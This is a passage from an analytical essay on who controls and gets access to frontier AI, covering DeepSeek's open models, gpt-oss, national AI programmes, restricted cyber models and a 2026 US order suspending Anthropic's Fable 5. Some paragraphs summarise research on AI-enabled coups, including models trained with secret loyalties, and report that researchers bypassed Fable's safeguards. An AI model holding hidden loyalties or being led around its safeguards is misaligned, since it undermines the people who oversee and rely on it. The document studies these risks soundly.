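The distinction between money and data centres is sound where seizure is concerned. A shareholder without control can't seize a model, whereas a government could seize the computers on its territory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names such seizure as a risk of building large data centres in undemocratic countries. But the reasoning as a whole is awkward, because if democracies must win, and a careful company must stay at the frontier to help them, then almost anything that keeps it there becomes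 justifiable, including money from the kind of government it is trying to beat.

Anthropic has also acted on the argument at some cost. Amodei said in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain that refusal, although the customers it lost may also have been learning to build competing models.

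### Power inside the leading democracy

Amodei accepts that a country can lead in AI without giving most of its citizens any more control over it. His January essay ranks the threats of AI-enabled tyranny by severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He writes that the companies could "brainwash their massive consumer user base", though they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He says governments should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

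Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. People who seize power have needed many others to go along with them, and the paper describes three ways AI could change this. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive in every copy, including those used by the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

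If one company or agency alone holds the kind of lead that Anthropic hopes for, the last danger grows with that lead. It is smaller if several American companies are about equally strong and can check one another. The number of leading companies therefore matters a great deal, but the argument that democracies must lead doesn't specify it.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to draw the leading companies into one national project. This would end the race between Western companies, could pool their computers and might keep secrets better. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concluded that a single project would be a mistake. The effects on security and on the race with China could go either way, since a huge American project might provoke China to speed up. A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because it would remove the competitors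 that might expose or resist an abuse.

Amodei proposes laws that would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. Courts or a review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons. He also wants independent tests of frontier models, with the power to block dangerous ones. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check on the company's power. Most of these ideas need legislation from the governments they would restrain, and the lead in AI might be established before those laws pass.

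The dispute reached a crisis early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman then said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

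Both OpenAI and Anthropic had a democratic argument. An elected government is accountable in a way that Anthropic is not, and a private firm that can veto military policy has a great deal of unelected power. But Anthropic was refusing uses that could weaken elections and courts, and any supplier may decline to sell something. OpenAI's own principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment, so both companies agreed that there are things they wouldn't do for a democracy, but they disagreed about how far to trust the government's assurances. Anthropic's refusal hurt the company, which suggests that Amodei meant what he had written about the danger from democratic governments.

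### Racing and resilience

Critics also question whether a lead would make anyone safer. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark responded to Amodei's proposed entente by arguing that if the United States raced China to build AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He argued that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so whoever builds one first would lose control of it, and each country has a selfish reason to hold back. *Against Aschenbrenner* contends that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the race that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing.

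Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives America time. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a dangerous moment, but with a two-month lead it would have to rush. This works only if the leader pauses. American companies would still be racing one another even if China were far behind, and nothing in the proposals requires them to use a lead for safety. Merging them would remove that pressure but bring back the problem of a single project. Amodei's mandatory tests are another way to ease the pressure, since they would slow every American company equally.

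*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs essay, objects to sorting countries by their form of government. It argues that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic, and that other countries should worry about whether a government is aggressive beyond its borders. This is a fair point about threats to Americans. It is less convincing about Uyghurs or people in Taiwan, and Amodei's fear is partly for Chinese people. But an American lead would help them only if it slowed their government's use of AI, and Anthropic's own paper says that the Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents.

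Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that powerful AI is safest in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that governments would struggle to enforce such limits as building models gets cheaper. They add that trying to do so would reduce competition, concentrate power and make society fragile, because many people and services would depend on the same few systems and fail together. They prefer resilience, by which they mean many defenders with good tools, several independent safeguards, and institutions that can recover from an attack.

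Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner starts with how quickly AI turns into power. They think that organisations absorb new technology slowly, so a company that is months ahead in the laboratory won't be able to rule the world within months. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that it could automate AI research. But they still expected the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they called resilience the most neglected defence.

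Resilience works best where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed more security bugs in one month with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. But Anthropic had given that access only to selected partners, so other defenders had to wait. Defence is harder in biology, because an attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders need vaccines, tests and treatments for millions of people. Amodei gives this as a reason for stricter controls on biological risks. It is a good reason to restrict the few abilities that would help someone make a pathogen, but a much weaker reason to let a handful of companies control everything else their models can do.

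## Open models and national programmes as state policy, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. R1 was about as good as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and resell the model. The company's free chatbot app set off a worldwide sell-off in technology shares the following week, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Governments had mostly argued about whether open models were too dangerous to allow, but after R1 many started to worry about whose open models the world would use.

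### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He explained why it published its work in an interview six months before R1, when few people outside China were following the company. In the interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as a team that kept learning. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, and that publishing attracted researchers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source more cultural than commercial, promised not to close DeepSeek's models, and said AI should be affordable to everyone.

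Sutskever made the recruitment part of this argument to Musk in 2016, but he expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to AGI. Liang, who also wants to build AGI, made no such exception.

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter that published part of the transcript in English, warns that he has not confirmed it. 李 and 温 (2026), two reporters at a Chinese business newspaper, write in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The remarks were therefore not meant for the public, though a founder talking to investors also has reason to promote his company.

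He told them that openness was DeepSeek's original intention, whereas Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, seemed to have been forced into it. He also said that giving the model away didn't hurt sales. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new computers pay for themselves in ten months, which he equated to a profit of about six times cost. Other companies may download the model and sell access to it, but they run it less efficiently and can't make money at that price. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, a competitor charging twenty times would take its customers.

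By this account, openness limits what DeepSeek can charge. Liang said that customers would use about as much at twice the price and that a company trying to maximise profit would charge more. He thought history would abandon anyone who tried to keep AI's gains for themselves. 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, adds that Liang thought AI might one day make up 10% of the economy, too much for any company to own, and that his staff cheered when he cut a new model's price to a quarter.

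Liang gave similar reasons for open release in 2024, when DeepSeek was obscure, and in 2026, when investors valued it at more than $50 billion, and the company kept publishing in between. This is better evidence of conviction than OpenAI or Meta has left. Meta now publishes a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself, which, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek would not do.

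But DeepSeek has not yet been tempted, as OpenAI was with GPT-3, to keep to itself a model that its competitors couldn't match. Liang said that the largest American models activated about 800 billion parameters at a time and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions, because China lacked the chips. He also said that the only thing he could not compromise on was keeping his team together, and openness helps with that. DeepSeek therefore probably released its models openly mainly because Liang believed in sharing or because he needed to keep researchers who did.

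That belief covers use, development and profits but not governance, since Liang decides what DeepSeek publishes. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

### What changed OpenAI's mind

Eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. He answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there agreed and it wasn't the highest priority (Willison, 2025). On 31 March he announced that an open-weight model was coming, and wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about it for a long time but "other priorities took precedence" (TMTPost, *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years*, 2025).

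On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger one performed close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller commercial models, on reasoning tests.

OpenAI publicly justified its open-weight release as democratic in several senses. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), it said the release would help to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few", a phrase Altman had drafted for the 2015 launch announcement but the founders left out. It said the models gave anyone the freedom to run and adapt AI on their own machines. It also said powerful open models would give countries it called "swing states" a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI".

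Two weeks later Altman explained the release more plainly, saying that without it the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models" (The Standard, *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*). He added that this wasn't the only factor, but that it "loomed large" (Newsio, 2025).

Competition was therefore the main reason for OpenAI's decision to release open weights. OpenAI could have acted on the democratic arguments for open weights during the years when it released no open-weight language model, but it acted on them only after R1. The US government's support for open models can't have prompted the decision either, because Altman announced it almost four months before the White House published its plan.

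It is less clear whether the competition that mattered was geopolitical or commercial. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made a wholly closed approach hard to justify. Developers had also been building on Llama, a strong open model from the American company Meta, for two years, and OpenAI had not responded with one of its own. OpenAI may have responded to DeepSeek because it was Chinese, as Altman's remark suggests, or because R1 was the first open model good enough to threaten OpenAI's sales. Both motives favour an open release, since a government that builds on DeepSeek is lost both to "democratic AI" and to OpenAI as a customer.

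Competition from Chinese open models was probably the deciding reason OpenAI released gpt-oss, and concern about Chinese influence may well have been a sincere supporting one. The language about the few and the many looks more like a way to justify the release. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that the company was keeping its most valuable technology to itself, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days after gpt-oss.

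Users of gpt-oss have more freedom than Llama 2's licence gave them. OpenAI released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, but set no limit on the size of the company using it. The smaller version can run on a good laptop.

### "Founded on American values"

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July, between OpenAI's announcement and its release. It gave three practical reasons for supporting open models: start-ups don't have to depend on one supplier, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards, so America needed leading ones "founded on American values".

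A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, calls this embrace of open models one of the most striking departures from the Biden administration. That overstates the break, because NTIA had already advised Biden against restricting weights. The reasoning changed more than the policy did, since NTIA had focused on how much danger a release would add, while the Action Plan focused on which country's models others would build on.

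The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer and does not propose that the government build or buy an open model. It asks agencies to help start-ups and academics buy computing power without long contracts, continue the research-resource pilot that began in 2024, and encourage small businesses to use open models. Companies therefore own the resulting models and can stop publishing them when it no longer suits them. Meta withheld its new flagship model nine months later, and the plan provided no substitute.

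In America's AI Action Plan, "American values" partly concern model output. The plan calls for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and for a federal agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommends testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Removing subjects the government dislikes from its guidance is itself a top-down choice, though the purchasing rule binds only companies that want federal contracts.

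Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that countries worried about their sovereignty may choose a downloadable Chinese model over a contract with an American provider. The Action Plan also calls for exporting American AI to allies, but a country that buys a complete American system of chips, cloud services and models depends on its suppliers. A country that downloads gpt-oss can keep using it after a quarrel with Washington. Open models are therefore the part of the plan that gives other countries the most independence.

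### China's offer to share

DeepSeek began as a private project, and Beijing took up open source afterwards. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, Chinese open source grew up as a subculture among engineers, and the state never treated it as strategic in the way it treated batteries or solar panels. In the month R1 came out, officials invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to advise them at a symposium. After DeepSeek's success, the premier praised open source in his annual address and the government committed to supporting it in its next five-year plan.

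Liang told investors in 2026 that the government "won't give me a single cent". That wasn't quite right, since the state's AI investment fund put in about 1 billion yuan of a round worth more than 50 billion, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang himself supplied 20 billion and the technology company Tencent 10 billion. The state probably has more influence through its power over companies and through the supply of domestic chips than through its small shareholding.

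On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In it, China called for cross-border open-source communities, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In 2023, Xi Jinping had similarly opposed technological monopolies and blocs formed along ideological lines.

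There is a good case for this position. Amodei's coalition would admit only countries that met its standards, and US chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead. A body open to every state would give Kenya or Bangladesh a seat. Chinese companies have also supplied something immediately useful, since anyone with suitable hardware can run R1 for free.

China's objections to monopoly in AI concern one country dominating others. Like the American phrase "democratic AI", they do not address how a government treats its own citizens. Opposing monopoly also suits a country that is behind, because free models lower the prices American companies can charge and make it harder for Washington to use access to AI as leverage. Free Llama models similarly limited what OpenAI could charge Meta's advertisers.

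Outsiders usually explain the companies' openness by one of three things:

- **Scarce computing power.** A company with too few chips can't serve customers all over the world. If it publishes the weights, other people's computers do that work, and their improvements are available to the company too.
- **Weak trust abroad.** Many foreign companies and governments won't send their data to a Chinese server. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app and Australia banned it from government devices, yet Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud within ten days of its release.
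- **Ideology.** Sharing the fruits of technology fits the Party's language about common benefit.

Liang's remarks partly support the first explanation, because he mentioned the chip shortage more often than any other. But he uses the shortage mainly to explain why he wants efficient models, and DeepSeek does run a profitable service. The second explains why foreigners adopted R1 so quickly better than it explains why Liang published, since he had committed to openness before many foreigners were interested. The third fits the order of events poorly, because the state embraced open source late. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead stresses the gains companies make internally and from the global community, which is closest to what Liang said.

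China offers its citizens more restricted AI than it offers the world. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under these rules, DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Some of this control remains in the released weights. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Foreign users can remove this control by retraining the models. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored subjects. Developers abroad can therefore use Chinese models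 in ways that companies in China may not offer to the public. Beijing evidently accepts this loss of control abroad but not at home, although by October 2026 it was drafting limits on some AI exports.

### Sovereignty as democracy

Countries that lead in neither chips nor models often combine the claim that AI should be accountable to the nation with the claim that this makes it more democratic, because the nation's voters choose its government. The second claim holds only if the voters' representatives control the AI, and in several of the best-known programmes a private company controls it.

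| Programme | What the state contributes | Who owns the result | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Political support and public contracts | Private shareholders | Anyone, for models it publishes; customers, for the rest |
| EU gigafactories | Part of the cost of large computing centres | Partnerships of public bodies and companies | Companies and researchers given computing time |
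| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised computing power and support for chosen start-ups | The start-ups, for their own models | Anyone, for models they publish |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Researchers' salaries and a supercomputer | Public universities | Anyone |

In February 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mistral's backers included the American investor Andreessen Horowitz, and that September ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became its largest shareholder. French voters have no more say over what Mistral builds than Americans have over OpenAI. They do gain a supplier subject to French and EU law, and some protection against an American supplier cutting them off. Mistral's open models offer more of this protection than its closed ones, and in December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, its largest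 model at the time, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

In February 2025 the European Commission set aside €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which it presented as a way for all of Europe's companies and scientists, not only the biggest, to train very large models. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres costing about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The plan democratises development, as the American research resource does on a much smaller scale. But the centres will need chips that Europe doesn't make, so they shift Europe's dependence from American models to American hardware.

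India's government described its AI programme, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, as democratising access to computing power. The programme offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 advanced chips for under a dollar an hour. In 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. Sarvam presented two models at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, then published their weights. The state pays for much of the computing, while Sarvam keeps ownership of the company and decides what to build next. That may be a fair bargain if it produces models that work well in Indian languages, which foreign developers have had less reason to serve.

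A working group on "democratizing AI resources" at the New Delhi summit produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, under which countries should help one another get affordable access to computing power, data and models. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. They could all do so because both documents are voluntary and don't require anyone to share chips or models. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that countries become sovereign by adopting the best technology, which he took to be American.

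Downloading another developer's open model is a cheaper route to sovereignty than any of these programmes. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using closed models to renting and using open ones to owning. It cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs, and warns that a price change, an outage or a new policy at one of them affects everybody who depends on it. The author works for Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models and would benefit from the argument. The argument is sound for the copies that people already have, but they still depend on DeepSeek or OpenAI for the next version. To reduce that reliance, the article advises countries to invest in open models of their own.

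In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of publicly funded models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They published the weights, the training code, the versions saved during training and the means to reconstruct the data, which is much more than came with R1, gpt-oss or Llama. A Swiss journalist who wants to know what shaped Apertus's answers can therefore check without asking a company.

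The universities also excluded data from websites that had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, even when the text had been collected before the request. This respects people whom most developers never consulted, but it leaves less text for training. Apertus was well behind R1 and gpt-oss at reasoning when it came out. The universities trained its 70-billion-parameter version with their own budget, on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips that Switzerland had already bought.

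Apertus is publicly owned, but the researchers chose its languages, data and licence without a public vote. The institutions that own it do answer to an elected parliament and have no shareholders, so they don't face the pressure that led Meta to withhold its best model. The universities have said they will keep improving Apertus, but they face the risk that BLOOM ran into, because the work depends on continued public funding.

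## Who may use the most capable models, April to June 2026

Anyone could download Apertus, but the strongest models of 2026 stayed on their developers' computers, and the developers decided who could use them. By April both Anthropic and OpenAI had models good enough at finding software flaws to help both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Both companies restricted access but disagreed about whom to admit, and OpenAI described its approach as democratic.

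### Picking partners or checking identities

On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release generally, to 11 organisations it had selected, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised the group up to $100 million of free use, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

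A week after Anthropic's first announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The first of the programme's three principles was "democratized access". OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use clear, objective criteria instead, such as identity checks. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

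| Programme | Who could get in | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations with widely used software that met its security requirements; open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme | Anthropic, which consulted its partners and the US government before expanding |
| Trusted Access (OpenAI) | Individuals who proved their identity; companies that requested access for a team | OpenAI, partly through automated checks |
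| GPT-5.4-Cyber, for Trusted Access's highest tiers | At first, vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | OpenAI, after further checks |

Individuals verified their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the firm Persona processed (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). Neither company's announcement describes how rejected applicants could appeal. Anthropic did suggest that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to do such work.

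OpenAI's method was fairer in one important respect. A security worker at a small firm could find out what OpenAI required and apply, whereas most such workers could only wait for Anthropic to choose them. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and could withdraw access, so it still decided centrally who could use its models, by setting rules instead of picking users by name.

The rules also became less objective at the higher tiers. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for "democratizing" cyber defence, based the tiers on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact, all of which require judgement. OpenAI gave priority to companies that protect thousands or millions of others, and expected to reach small hospitals and school districts through intermediaries. Anthropic had chosen its partners in a similar way. In May, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, again as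 a limited preview, for defenders of critical infrastructure.

The two companies were also restricting somewhat different things. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of a model already on general sale, with fewer refusals for security work, while Mythos Preview was a new model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI could therefore widen access at less risk, and it gave up little in April by criticizing plans that limit such systems to "a very small number of approved partners".

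Anthropic can answer that people don't need to use a model to benefit from it. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair a flaw in Windows, a clinic that has never heard of the model is safer, just as patients can benefit from a drug-design model that only laboratories use. But the clinic depends on Anthropic having picked the right companies, and much of its software may come from firms that Anthropic overlooked. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

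Concern about misuse was probably the deciding reason for Anthropic's restriction. The company gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, though its partners were also valuable customers who would pay once their credits ran out. OpenAI's democratic argument seems to have been a supporting reason that helps explain why individuals could apply, but OpenAI still decided who got the most permissive model based on risk. In October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's design by opening three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

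### Access for everyone, from whom?

In the principles he published for OpenAI on 26 April, Altman used democratisation to mean that everyone should have access to AI and that "democratic processes" should settle the key decisions about it. This covers both use and governance, and is broader than the consumer choice that OpenAI had mostly meant by democracy in 2025.

Altman presented the future as a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and power being spread among many people. He said OpenAI would help bring about the second by putting general AI into as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he had left out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. His account allows OpenAI to remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation.

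This omission matters because OpenAI could give everyone an excellent assistant and still control it, as it does with its API. People would have some protection only if they could switch to a competitor or hold a model's weights themselves.

In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan dated 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that a good future couldn't be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains. They wanted many people, companies and countries to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", and listed open ecosystems and public oversight among the things that matter. But a company that builds on OpenAI's API would fit that description, and the plan doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping rival suppliers in business or publishing more weights. OpenAI's three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the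 economy and give everyone a "personal AGI".

Altman and Pachocki compared AI to electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison suits their argument about use, since households gained a great deal from electric light without owning a power station. But American states regulated what utilities could charge, and from the 1930s many farmers bought power from co-operatives they owned. OpenAI's plan has no equivalent of this price regulation or customer ownership.

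The governance proposals are even vaguer. Altman and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary, which would be a real transfer of power if governments created it. Neither document explains how the public would make decisions until then. The Decoder asked how democratic decisions would work while AI laboratories were putting millions into political campaign groups. Altman also reserved the right to trade some of people's "empowerment" for more resilience, and promised to be open about such changes.

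In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, found no such promise in the 2026 version.

### The order of 12 June

Four days after OpenAI published its plan, the US government itself made a key decision about AI. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities generally. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, so they blocked many harmless requests.

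On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

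Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learnt that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that if a flaw this small justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

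Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it later tested its claim. The Amazon report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. In 2024, NTIA had considered the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much they add to what people can already do. On this evidence, the bypass added little.

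The government nevertheless had a case for acting fast. Someone had bypassed the safeguards within three days of the release, and officials couldn't know how much further a determined attacker would get. Suspending a closed model is also reversible, unlike publishing its weights. But because Anthropic kept control of the models, a letter from one official could cut off all their users.

On 14 June security experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised their letter, and nearly 150 people had signed within two days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026) argued that the order took good tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The signatories didn't all favour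 regulating AI, but if the government was going to do it, they wanted scientific evaluations, time for companies to fix problems, and rules made through "a democratic rule-making process".

That request used "democratic" in an older and more precise sense than OpenAI did. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, and people affected can challenge it in court. Lutnick had instead sent a confidential letter to one company. His department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked in June for the legal basis, technical evidence and criteria behind the order.

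The legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release usually means handing over something like source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from listed countries, yet he restricted nearly all foreigners.

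The department could reply that foreign users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic had given the same warning when it asked for action against Chinese companies. It had also asked for tighter export controls on chips, and the government was now using export controls against Anthropic.

### Government lists

The order ended in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according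 to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also flagged more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models for testing, quick reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treated these measures as conditions for the model's return.

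Security concerns probably contributed to the order, even if hostility left over from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did too. The administration also restrained OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to do so in advance. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties. Politico reported that Amodei had refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

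Two months after criticising plans that relied on a few approved partners, OpenAI agreed to a government access process and launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, which it didn't name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told staff privately that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. In public, OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", DW reported. The two statements are consistent and suggest that OpenAI did want wide access, but it wasn't prepared to fight the government for it, the way Anthropic briefly had over Fable.

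Officials and companies disagreed about whether the government was approving anyone. OpenAI said customers had to get government clearance first (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). When the limits ended and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June in which President Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*).

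Because OpenAI had formally volunteered, companies and customers had no licensing decision to contest, which made the arrangement harder to challenge. In August a group of senators warned that developers and allies would avoid relying on American models if the government could restrict them at any time on "non-public requirements" (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By then access had also become a trade dispute because of Chinese open models, and Anthropic had not signed an industry letter defending open weights.

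### Who controls the two companies

The companies still make most decisions about access, so it matters who can overrule their managers. Neither company announced a public consultation about who should get these models, although both had asked the public how chatbots should behave.

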